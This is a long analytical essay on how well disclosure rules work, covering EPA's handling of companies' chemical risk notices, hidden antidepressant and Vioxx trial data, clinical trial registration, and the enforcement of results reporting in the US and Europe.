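Companies often claimed a chemical's name as confidential business information. According to EPA figures cited in a statement from environmental groups on the news site Common Dreams (2010), companies claimed secrecy for the identities of more than 40 per cent of the hundreds of chemicals in notices from fiscal years 2006 to 2009. In a separate count summarised by the Environmental Defense Fund, more than a quarter of section 8(e) notices contained confidentiality claims, and 80 per cent of those claims covered the chemical's identity. By that count, companies withheld the name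 in at least a fifth of all notices.

Companies defend withholding a chemical's identity by saying it is intellectual property. This argument has some merit when the substance is still in the laboratory, since a notice naming it could show a rival what the company was developing, and few people outside the laboratory would be exposed. The argument is much weaker for a chemical already in use, because workers who handle it need to know what it is to protect themselves.

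For many years EPA rarely challenged companies' confidentiality claims. According to the environmental groups, it ruled against the company every time it did review one. In 2010 the agency announced that it would begin reviewing the claims and would publish chemical names when it found no good reason for secrecy, and the industry objected. In 2017 and 2018 EPA added roughly 500 notices a year to ChemView, its public database, but then almost entirely stopped adding them.

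### Three years without publication

The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* revealed in late 2021 that EPA had almost stopped posting the substantial-risk notices it received from companies. The agency had posted 481 notices in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only one since the start of 2019. Companies had kept filing them. Two EPA scientists, who asked not to be named because they feared retaliation, told the reporter that the agency had received at least 1,240 more, including reports of cancer and damage to the nervous system.

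The scientists also said that EPA had put the notices into an internal system that was hard to search and had not copied them into the databases that risk assessors used most. One of them said that notices were "just going into a black hole", and the other thought it very likely that EPA had reached the wrong conclusions in some chemical assessments as a result. EPA rejected this account and said that staff reviewed every notice and routinely used the studies, but it conceded that its internal system could be cumbersome.

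Why EPA stopped posting the notices is also in dispute. The agency blamed a shortage of staff and contractors and the amount of manual work involved. Staff told The Intercept that EPA had moved some of the people who entered notices to another project, an online tool, known inside the agency as the "pizza tracker", that let chemical companies follow their applications for approval. EPA acknowledged giving the tool priority while resources for posting dwindled, but denied moving money specifically from one to the other. Eve Gartner, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, suspected that the industry had lobbied for the halt. She offered no direct evidence, and an understaffed manual process could have collapsed without any lobbying. Even so, EPA chose to improve its service to companies while the public could not see those companies' warnings.

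Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents government whistleblowers, sued EPA under the Freedom of Information Act in January 2022 for the missing notices and for records showing who had ordered the halt. EPA began posting again later that month, according to PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022). EPA had already promised to deal with the backlog when it had the resources, so it might have resumed eventually without the lawsuit, but it had given no date.

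The backlog was larger than the staff's figure suggested. In November 2022, EPA (2022) announced that it had published more than 3,300 records from the missing three years. Initial notices numbered about 550 a year, so this total probably includes follow-up reports. The agency said it would try to post complete new notices within a week of receiving them, and would add those from before 2019 as resources allowed.

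The companies sent their findings to EPA during those three years, and nobody accused them of breaking the reporting rule. The failure came afterwards at EPA, which had no legal duty to publish the notices and had not assigned enough people to do it. The notices returned to public view because employees talked to a reporter and an organisation sued.

### What EPA did with the warnings

A notice may be added to a database without anyone acting on it. EPA lists advisories, testing rules and regulations among the uses of section 8(e) data, but does not say how many notices contributed to any of them. The best evidence of whether notices lead to action comes from individual chemicals.

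DuPont introduced GenX as a replacement for PFOA and sent EPA 16 section 8(e) reports about it between 2006 and 2013. In laboratory tests, GenX caused many of the same problems as PFOA, including cancer and reproductive harm. This time the company had disclosed its findings and EPA had made them public, but the agency made no announcement and took no action to protect people. When The Intercept wrote about the reports in 2016, an EPA employee told it that many such notices "just get filed away".

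In October 2021 EPA finally published assessments, based largely on DuPont's reports, that found GenX chemicals to be very toxic. The assessments also used a newer notice from Chemours, which had taken over the business, reporting that about 80 per cent of blood samples from workers at a plant abroad had tested positive for one of the chemicals. By the time the assessments came out, GenX had reached the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina. Full compliance with the reporting duty had not prevented this, although the reports did give EPA data to start its assessment with.

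The same reporter had searched ChemView in 2019 and found section 8(e) reports on 40 other new chemicals in the PFAS family, the group that includes PFOA and GenX. Their effects in animals included convulsions, bleeding in the lungs and several cancers. All 40 had reached the market, and none was regulated when The Intercept returned to the subject in 2021. These cases show that a serious finding could remain in a public database for years without leading to any restriction, but they are weak evidence about notices in general because the reporter chose a group that was already a concern.

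Part of the reason lies outside section 8(e), because a reporting duty will not achieve much if the agency that receives the reports has little power to respond. *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the legal standards for restricting a chemical were so high that they discouraged EPA from trying, and that the agency gave the law low priority. Congress has since amended the act, but EPA complained in 2021 that it had not received enough money for its new responsibilities.

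Companies sometimes acted when EPA did not. Besides the warnings and label changes already described, some told the agency that a finding had led them to change how they made or handled a chemical, or to begin further studies. According to EWG, EPA brokered a voluntary agreement in 2006 with DuPont, 3M and other companies to phase out PFOS and PFOA. Disclosure clearly helped bring about this agreement, but section 8(e) was only partly responsible, because some of the most damaging evidence on PFOA had come from Bilott's lawsuit.

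EPA used information from the DuPont settlement in a series of drinking-water orders for the area around Washington Works, and was still using it more than a decade after the case. A 2017 amendment requires any water supply there with more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA to be treated or replaced with water from another source. DuPont's own guideline was 1,000 parts per trillion, and the company knew in 1987 that local tap water exceeded it.

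## Registering clinical trials before the results are known

EPA could not have noticed that DuPont's 176 rat studies were missing, because it did not know DuPont had run them. A duty to register studies is meant to expose such gaps. Medical journals began to require trial registration in 2004, the year disputes over an antidepressant and a painkiller made hidden trial data a public issue.

### The paroxetine trials

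GSK ran three randomised trials comparing paroxetine with a placebo (a dummy pill) in depressed children and adolescents. Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, set out the results in the *Complaint* that opened his lawsuit in June 2004.

| Trial | GSK's final report | Main outcomes | "Emotional lability", drug against placebo | What GSK had made public by June 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 329 | 1998 | No significant benefit on either of two | 6.5% against 1.1% | A full journal article |
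| Study 377 | 1998 | No significant benefit on either of two | 4.4% against 3.2% | A conference presentation in 1999 |
| Study 701 | 2001 | Placebo did better than the drug | 3.6% against 1.4% | No publication |

GSK used the label "emotional lability" for suicidal thoughts and acts, as well as for crying and mood swings. The numbers were small (the 6.5 per cent in Study 329 was six patients), but across the three trials, some behaviours that may have been suicidal were about twice as common in patients taking the drug.

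Study 329 was the only one of the three with any favorable results. The drug beat the placebo on three of five secondary measures, and on another outside the original plan. According to the complaint, an internal document from 1998 set GSK the target of "effectively manag[ing] the dissemination of these data" to limit the commercial damage, and recommended a full article on Study 329. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts that a medical communications company drafted that article with limited input from its named authors. When it appeared, a GSK product manager told the sales force that it showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". The FDA had never approved paroxetine for anyone under 18, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses. In 2002 they wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents.

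GSK gave the FDA the three final reports that year, when it applied to market the drug for children with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In June 2003 Britain's drug regulator estimated that the drug multiplied the risk of self-harm and suicidal behaviour in depressed young people by 1.5 to 3.2, and its advisers said under-18s should not take it for depression. The FDA made a similar recommendation nine days later. GSK wrote to British doctors that its trials had failed to show a benefit, but according to Spitzer it did not send American doctors the same information.

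No law required GSK to publish its trials, so Spitzer sued for consumer fraud. KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the lawsuit was the first to argue that suppressing negative trial results was illegal. GSK denied hiding anything. Its spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data through posters, letters to doctors and meetings, and was settling to avoid the cost of a long case. The complaint partly supports this, since it mentions that Study 377 was presented at a conference, but such disclosures were little help to doctors who relied on journals.

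GSK settled that August for $2.5 million, less than a twentieth of one year's sales of the drug for young people with mood disorders. The more important term was a public register of results. The consent order gave GSK until the end of 2005 to post summaries of all trials completed since late December 2000, and of any earlier ones likely to matter to a doctor's judgement, according to the Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*. For new drugs, GSK had to post results within ten months of the first sale, according to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal. Outsiders used the register. In *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) analysed what they describe as a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials. Earlier reviewers had worked only from the trials submitted for the drug's first approval.

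British prosecutors also investigated whether GSK had been slow to tell the regulator about the risk to under-18s. They dropped the case because the laws in force at the time were too weak, according to the Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*.

In 2015, *Restoring Study 329*, by Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, reanalysed the trial from the original data. It found no benefit from paroxetine on any outcome in the original plan, and more harm than on placebo. Depression scores had fallen by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, MDedge reported, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial still complicates research. In August 2026, *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, by Gong, Zeng and colleagues, examined how far older trials with data problems had shifted estimates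 of what works for adolescents.

### The missing heart attacks in a Vioxx trial

The painkiller was rofecoxib (Vioxx), which Merck withdrew in September 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An earlier trial, VIGOR, had compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller. The New England Journal of Medicine's 2000 article on VIGOR left out three heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib. When the journal's editors objected in December 2005, the authors replied that the three heart attacks happened after a preset cut-off date. The editors answered that Merck had chosen the date shortly before the trial ended, and that it was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems, the side effect rofecoxib was meant to reduce.

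Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, write that undisclosed safety problems with the drugs paroxetine and rofecoxib had increased the public's desire for information about trials.

### What an advance entry reveals

A registry entry is a short form. The World Health Organization's 2006 version has 20 items, including the sponsor, the treatment, the target number of patients, the date the first patient joins, and the primary outcome, which is the main measure the researchers will use to judge the treatment. *The ICMJE and URM* (Van der Weyden, 2007) lists all 20.

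If GSK had registered its three trials of paroxetine in young patients before they began, a doctor who read the article on Study 329 could have looked up the drug and found the other two, whose results had not been published. The doctor would then have had a reason to ask for those results, which the registry entries would not have included.

The entry for Study 329 would also have named its two primary outcomes, so the doctor could have seen that the drug had succeeded only on other measures. The more measures a trial has, the more likely it is that at least one will show a benefit by chance. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If a useless drug is tested on one measure, the risk of a false finding is therefore 1 in 20. With eight unrelated measures, the risk of at least one false finding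 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. The risk for Study 329's eight measures would be lower, since measures of depression overlap. Researchers can exploit this risk by choosing their main outcome after seeing the data, which is known as outcome switching. If they have named the outcome in advance, anyone can detect the switch by comparing the article with the entry.

Registration is less useful for finding hidden harms. An entry would not normally show that a company planned to record suicidal acts under the same heading as crying. The 2015 team could reclassify some of these events because it had the original case report forms for about a third of the 275 patients, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. Registration would not have revealed the VIGOR cut-off date either, because none of the 20 items covers it.

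### The 1997 law and the editors' rule

Congress had required registration since 1997, but only for trials that tested whether a treatment worked against a "serious or life-threatening" condition and that ran under an FDA application to study a new drug. The National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry for these entries, in 2000.

A company could comply with this law and disclose almost nothing. It had to name the treatment, but the law did not say how informative the name must be. Zarin and colleagues found that in May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries had an uninformative name such as "investigational drug". The registry had no field for the primary outcome until October 2004, and companies never had to fill it in.

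In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that after September 2005 its members would refuse to publish trials that were not in a free public registry. The committee was small and had no legal powers or authority over other journals, but its members edited the New England Journal of Medicine, The Lancet, JAMA and several other leading titles. Zarin and colleagues counted the entries on ClinicalTrials.gov before and after the deadline.

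| Who registered the trial | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal bodies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

These are trials that gave people a treatment. The total including observational studies rose by 73 per cent in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714.

The editors' rule almost certainly caused most of this increase. New entries surged in the weeks around the deadline, and *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* shows that registrations in a Japanese registry peaked in the same month and then fell. The 1997 law cannot explain the increase, because it did not cover trials running outside an FDA drug application. Those made up 45 per cent of the company trials added that summer, compared with 4 per cent in May.

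The editors succeeded where Congress had not partly because their rule required companies to register trials before knowing the results. A company may be happy never to publish a failed trial, but at the outset it does not know that the trial will fail, so it has to reveal that the trial exists to keep the option of publishing a success in a leading journal. The editors also needed no inspectors or courts to enforce the rule. But such a rule has no effect on research that a sponsor never means to publish in a journal, which would include most of the safety tests that AI developers run.

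The totals overstate the value of the new entries, because many were late or incomplete. The rule applied to trials already under way, so researchers registered many after patients had joined. Companies left the primary outcome blank in 24 per cent of the trials they added that summer. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239.

By January 2007 the committee's journals seldom received an unregistered trial, according to Van der Weyden, a committee member. Progress was slower elsewhere. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of studies covering 5,144 trials, estimates that the registered share rose from 25 per cent in 2005 to 52 per cent in 2015. Researchers also often registered trials late. *Challenges for funders in monitoring compliance with policies on clinical trials registration* reports that all 175 of the trials it reviewed from Britain's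 Medical Research Council were in a public registry. But of the 44 trials from 2011 to 2013 in the council's preferred registry, researchers had registered only half in advance.

### Antidepressants before and after registration

To measure publication bias, researchers need a full list of trials, including unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list for drugs submitted for approval. Companies must tell the agency in advance about every trial they intend to use in an application, specify how they will analyse the results, and later hand over the raw data. This protected the FDA's decisions from selective reporting, but it didn't help doctors reading journals.

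Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the matching journal articles. The trials covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 adult patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies or their researchers published 37 of those. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that made them look positive, and only 3 were reported in line with the FDA's judgement. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials were positive, but the FDA had judged only 51 per cent positive.

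The articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the drugs did help, but less than doctors would have believed. Unpublished trials were about as large as published ones, so small size probably doesn't explain why they went unpublished. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held the results back or journals had turned them down, but a registry would reveal that results were missing in either case.

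Most of those trials took place before registration became normal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published accurately, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones (47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs). The drugs' benefit was exaggerated by 0.05, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs. There was no sign of bias for the two newest drugs.

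The follow-up lists the trials' registry numbers, which allows a rough check on whether registration mattered. All eight negative trials with a number reached a journal, although two appeared only in a combined article that presented them as a success. Of the seven without a number, only one reached a journal. This fits the theory well, but five of those seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one developer's habits could account for most of the difference.

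Turner's team thinks it reasonable to credit much of the improvement to registration and the later legal duty to post results, but accepts that things might have improved anyway. By then antidepressants had been the subject of lawsuits and a series of critical studies, including the team's own, so a company that hid a trial's results ran a much greater risk of embarrassment.

### Heart trials and the year 2000

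Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a greater change. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

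Some direct evidence suggests that fixing the main outcome in advance mattered. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment produced a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have counted as successes.

The dates fit this explanation less well. Registering a trial before publication is a much weaker commitment than registering it before the first patient joins, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. If registration at the outset made the difference, those 18 should have been positive more often, as the older trials were. Only one of them was, a rate similar to the one in seven among the other later trials. Registration may still have helped, because researchers who register halfway through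 a trial also commit themselves before they know the result.

Much else changed around 2000. Medical journals were adopting CONSORT, a set of trial-reporting standards published in 1996 and tightened in 2001. The institute's own staff were directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations. For example, the later trials were no more likely to compare the treatment with a rival drug instead of a placebo. But they say their design does not allow causal inferences.

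Very large trials of any kind also often fail to show a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 mega-trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

A similar trend can easily arise without any new registration rule. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) covers 35 fertility trials from four leading journals, all of which had required registration for years. The share of trials without a significant main result still rose, from 3 of 5 in 2010–2015 to 9 of 12 in 2021–2025. Over the same period, the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20 to 83 per cent. The sample is tiny, but a before-and-after comparison would have made a registry introduced in 2016 look effective.

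The surge in registrations in 2005 is much better evidence of cause and effect than changes in what researchers publish, because it followed a deadline within weeks and few other explanations fit. Changes in publishing take years to appear, and by then several reforms have had time to take effect. To separate the effects of those reforms, researchers would need to compare similar trials that came under a registration rule at different times, or under different rules at the same time.

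### Outcomes that changed after registration

A registry entry exposes outcome switching only if someone compares it with the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals belonged to the editors' committee that had required registration. For each of the 67 trials, the team looked for a plan dated before the trial began, used the registry entry if it could find no such plan, and checked every outcome against the article.

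The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial that were not labelled as new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter, while The Lancet published most of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

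CONSORT lets researchers change a trial's planned outcomes if they say so in the article, and the team counted any change declared this way as correct reporting. Editors at the Annals of Internal Medicine therefore missed the point when they objected that a trial's original plan can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The editors had a better case when they complained that registry entries were often vague or out of date. For one trial, the team itself found three different lists of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period.

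The team also did not judge whether the switches altered a trial's conclusions, and many may have been harmless. Trials in the New England Journal of Medicine correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, so the journal's main problem was with secondary ones. Earlier research is more worrying. A 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that, in a typical study, 31 per cent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. When researchers could tell which way a switch went, it favoured a statistically significant result half the time.

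The New England Journal of Medicine replied that any interested reader could compare an article with its registry entry. Goldacre's team took between one and seven hours to do this for a single trial, and few doctors could spare that much time. JAMA's editors suggested that inaccurate entries were more the responsibility of registry staff. But registry staff don't decide what appears in a journal, so in practice nobody had the job of checking.

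Some journals have tried to remove the incentive to switch. Under a system called Registered Reports, researchers submit their plan before they begin, and the journal provisionally decides whether to publish based on the question and the methods. By late 2021, more than 300 journals offered this option, according to Turner's follow-up, but major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

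## Posting trial results: compliance and enforcement

Registering a trial makes its existence public but does not oblige anyone to reveal what it found. Congress added that duty in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which requires sponsors of many trials to post a summary of their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes them. People disagreed for years about which trials the act covered, until the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) settled the question with a 2016 rule, *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission*, which took effect in January 2017.

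### Which trials must report, and when

For drugs, the duty covers trials beyond phase 1 (the first small studies in people). For devices, it covers trials that compare the device with something else and measure patients' health, but not small feasibility studies. In both cases, the duty applies only if the FDA regulates the product and the trial has some link to the United States.

ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and most of them did not have to report results, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials without results in October 2020, and the US law clearly covered only four of them. The exemption for phase 1 trials is the most troubling for safety, because those trials may be the first to show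 that a drug harms people.

The 2016 rule closed one large gap by requiring sponsors to post results even if the FDA never approves the product, for trials that finished on or after January 18, 2017. Abandoning a failed drug no longer exempts a company from posting the results of those trials.

Results are due one year after the "primary completion date", when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. If a company testing a new migraine drug examines the last patient on June 1, 2025, it must submit the results by June 1, 2026. If it is still developing the drug, it can file a certificate before that deadline and delay the results until 30 days after the FDA approves the drug, but no more than two years from filing. Doctors might not see the results until the middle of 2028. The company can also request an extension for good cause, which the National Library of Medicine (NLM)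 says officials grant only in limited circumstances.

NLM staff check each submission before it counts as finished, and often send it back more than once. TranspariMED, a European group that campaigns for sponsors to publish their trials, reports in *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* that the United States spends up to $14.5 million a year on these reviews.

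### From a warning letter to a daily fine

The FDA first warns the sponsor in a letter, called a pre-notice, that results appear to be missing and that the agency will check again in 30 days. If the FDA then determines that the sponsor has broken the law, it must issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which it publishes. The sponsor has another 30 days to correct the violation. After that, the FDA can seek a fine for each day the violation continues. The statute sets the maximum at $10,000 a day, and adjustments for inflation had raised it to $14,724 by 2025, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. At that rate, a sponsor could owe $5.4 million for a single trial after a year.

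However, the daily fine starts only after the FDA sends a notice, so the threat depends on the agency's willingness to send one. A trial sponsor that has withheld results for ten years without receiving a notice owes no daily fine. Before the daily fine begins, the FDA can seek only $10,000, again adjusted for inflation, for all the violations it proves in one proceeding. Under the chemical law, by contrast, EPA could count 7,204 days against DuPont, starting when the company obtained its data.

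The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, can also withhold grants from sponsors that don't report. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) wrote in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* that NIH had historically declined to use this power. An official audit criticised NIH in 2022, and the agency has since sent grantees more than 300 letters about possible violations.

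### How many trials report

Chemical studies that companies have failed to report can't be counted, but anyone can download the ClinicalTrials.gov records and look for trials without results. It is harder to work out which of those trials the law covers.

Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, used an algorithm to pick out trials that the law probably covered. In a sample of these that the team examined, 45 per cent of the industry-funded trials and 6 per cent of the NIH-funded trials were in fact exempt from reporting. But even if none of the exempt trials had posted results, the true reporting rates would rise only to about 20 per cent on time and 56 per cent overall.

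In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) could use the clearer definitions in the 2016 rule. They applied its criteria to every entry on the registry, removed 666 trials with a certificate of delay and dropped any trial whose status was unclear. They also gave sponsors credit for results that NLM was still reviewing.

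In the most recent count, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6 per cent of studies "highly likely" to be covered by the reporting requirement, and past their deadline, had no results on the registry. It did not say how many of the other studies had reported late.

| Count | Trials included | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 that ended between January 2008 and August 2012, many of them exempt | 13.4% | 38.3% |
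| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 due under the 2016 rule by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA | Trials very likely to be covered, 2026 | Not given | 70.4% |

The first two rows can't be fairly compared as before and after, because their methods differ so much. Between the second and third, the share of trials with no results fell from 36 to about 30 per cent. Some of that is probably real improvement, but sponsors have also had seven more years to deal with the trials that were overdue in 2019. The number of trials with missing results has barely changed. Ramachandran and colleagues put it at almost 3,000 in January 2021, and in March 2026 the FDA wrote to sponsors about more than 3,000, although its figure includes some trials that may have been delayed in quality review.

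### Why sponsors miss the deadline

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who write about FDA rules, disagree in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In their experience, most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who should report. Sometimes the sponsor no longer exists. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two other lawyers say that researchers tend to focus on journal publication and may not know about the separate duty to post results.

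The 2019 data mostly support the lawyers. Trials sponsored by the US government, which has no share price to protect, were the least likely to be reported on time, at 31.4 per cent. The sponsors with the most trials had 17 times the odds of reporting that the sponsors with the fewest had, presumably because they employ people to do it. Many sponsors were also only a little late. The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows.

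One result fits Makary's suspicion better. Companies were more likely than other sponsors to meet the deadline, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. One would expect this if most companies had good reporting systems and a few deliberately held back particular results. But bankrupt companies could produce the same pattern, and nobody can check whether the missing results are unfavourable until they are reported.

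### Ten notices and no known fine

By July 2026, the FDA's list on *ClinicalTrials.gov* showed eight formal notices. They went to five companies, two doctors and an Italian research foundation, and none of the recipients was a major drug maker. The list recorded no fines. The FDA sent its first notice, to Acceleron Pharma, in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law.

In October 2026, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). That brings the total to at least ten notices, while thousands of trials are missing results.

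In 2023, the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored them. The FDA (2024) refused both requests. It said no software could reliably identify which trials the law covers, so its staff had to check non-public documents for each one. To fine a sponsor, it would also have to prove the violation at a hearing before an administrative judge, and the sponsor could then appeal twice. The agency preferred to spend its limited resources on work that affected public health more directly.

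These are reasonable grounds for choosing cases carefully, but they don't explain why the agency had never brought one. A single successful case against a well-known sponsor would have shown other sponsors that the agency was willing to impose the fine. The FDA also said that more than 430 inspections had found few violations. That is hard to reconcile with the registry data, unless inspectors mostly visit the better-organised sponsors.

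The petitioners also wanted the FDA to prioritize trials of approved products that patients already use widely. The FDA puts unapproved products first, partly because doctors can read about approved ones on the label and in the agency's published reviews. The FDA has a point, since its reviewers see far more data than the registry holds. However, a label may include little about a trial of an unapproved use, such as paroxetine for depressed teenagers.

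The group did get the FDA to publish pre-notices, which had been private. On December 4, 2023, the agency posted all of them online and promised to add new ones every quarter.

### What a letter can achieve

The FDA's private letters, called pre-notices, worked surprisingly well. Ramachandran and colleagues used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain all 58 sent between 2013 and April 2021, of which 57 concerned missing results. By August 2021, more than 90 per cent of those 57 recipients had posted the missing information, and those who responded took a median of about three weeks. The first three sponsors to receive a formal notice all posted their results within a month.

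There was no comparison group, and FDA staff had picked the cases by hand, so some of these sponsors might have reported anyway. But so many overdue results appeared within weeks of a letter that it was probably not a coincidence. The FDA had never fined anyone, so recipients were not reacting to past fines. The details of the letter may have mattered more, because such a letter makes one person responsible for dealing with the missing result. In its March 2026 pre-notice to Duchesnay, the FDA addressed a named vice president, identified the trial, asked for a written answer within 30 days and warned of fines and possible prosecution.

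Duchesnay's case also shows the limits of this approach. The trial tested a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents. The company had entered results into the system as recently as June 2022 but never completed the submission, which looks more like neglect than concealment. The letter evidently did not settle the matter, because the company was one of the two that received a formal notice in October. That notice came after about seven months instead of the promised 30 days.

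The FDA also uses pre-notices sparingly. It had sent 232 by April 2026, according to Wicks and Clissold, or roughly 35 a year after the 58 that Ramachandran's team studied. None of those 58 went to a federal agency, although government sponsors had the worst compliance record. Sending a letter takes little work, but the FDA has to do substantial checking first.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA tried a less laborious method, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. That was nearly ten times the number of pre-notices it had sent in thirteen years. The reminders went to sponsors that "do not appear" to have submitted results or that may not have finished quality review, so the agency did not have to establish each violation first. If most lapses are due to carelessness, the reminders could clear much of the backlog with little effort. They would do less about a sponsor that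 is hiding something, since the FDA presented them as a step before any regulatory action.

The FDA does not appear to have published a figure for the response. This is a missed opportunity, because the agency has a list of the trials and could count how many have since posted results. Leadership changes may not have helped. Makary resigned in May, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that his acting successor resigned effective December 4.

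Outsiders have taken on some of the monitoring. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists overdue trials by name, ranks their sponsors, and compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has claimed. The researchers say they built it because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance, and they were still updating it in November 2026.

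### Reminders and rankings in Europe

The Oxford team has also ranked sponsors in Europe, where the rules likewise give them a year to post results. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) checked 7,274 trials that were due to report on the older European registry and found results for about half. They also built a website to continue the audit.

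National regulators then began to press sponsors directly, using lists of overdue trials from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* describes the situation in autumn 2022. Belgium's regulator had contacted the sponsors of 577 trials, who then posted results for 45 per cent of them. Denmark's regulator had "intensified" its talks with the sponsors of about 300 trials, and about 230 of those trials had results by then.

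Belgium could fine a sponsor up to €250,000, at least five times the maximum in most other countries that had set one, but Denmark got a better response from sponsors. Persistence may therefore have mattered more than the size of the possible fine, although the two countries' lists covered different trials. Regulators in France, Italy and Spain did not answer TranspariMED's questions about what they were doing. Of the 15 large sponsors in Europe with very weak records for posting results, 12 were in France or Italy.

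This pattern suggests that pressure from a regulator improved compliance. The effect of the rankings is harder to isolate, because sponsors were receiving letters while the rankings were public. The rankings at least showed regulators and campaigners where to direct their efforts, but 3,055 results were still missing across Europe.

### The new European registry

A new EU regulation took effect in 2022, along with a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (Bruckner, May 2026) covers the first 234 trials that were due to post results there. Sponsors had posted results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and had made no substantive results public for the other 98.

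Bruckner's team found 47 documents that sponsors had uploaded as trial results but that left out data on a main outcome, the number of participants or both. In some cases the researchers could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Sponsors could upload almost anything as a PDF, apparently because no regulator read the files. An automatic count of uploads would have treated these documents as compliance. The American quality reviews are meant to catch such submissions, which makes the reviews easier to justify.

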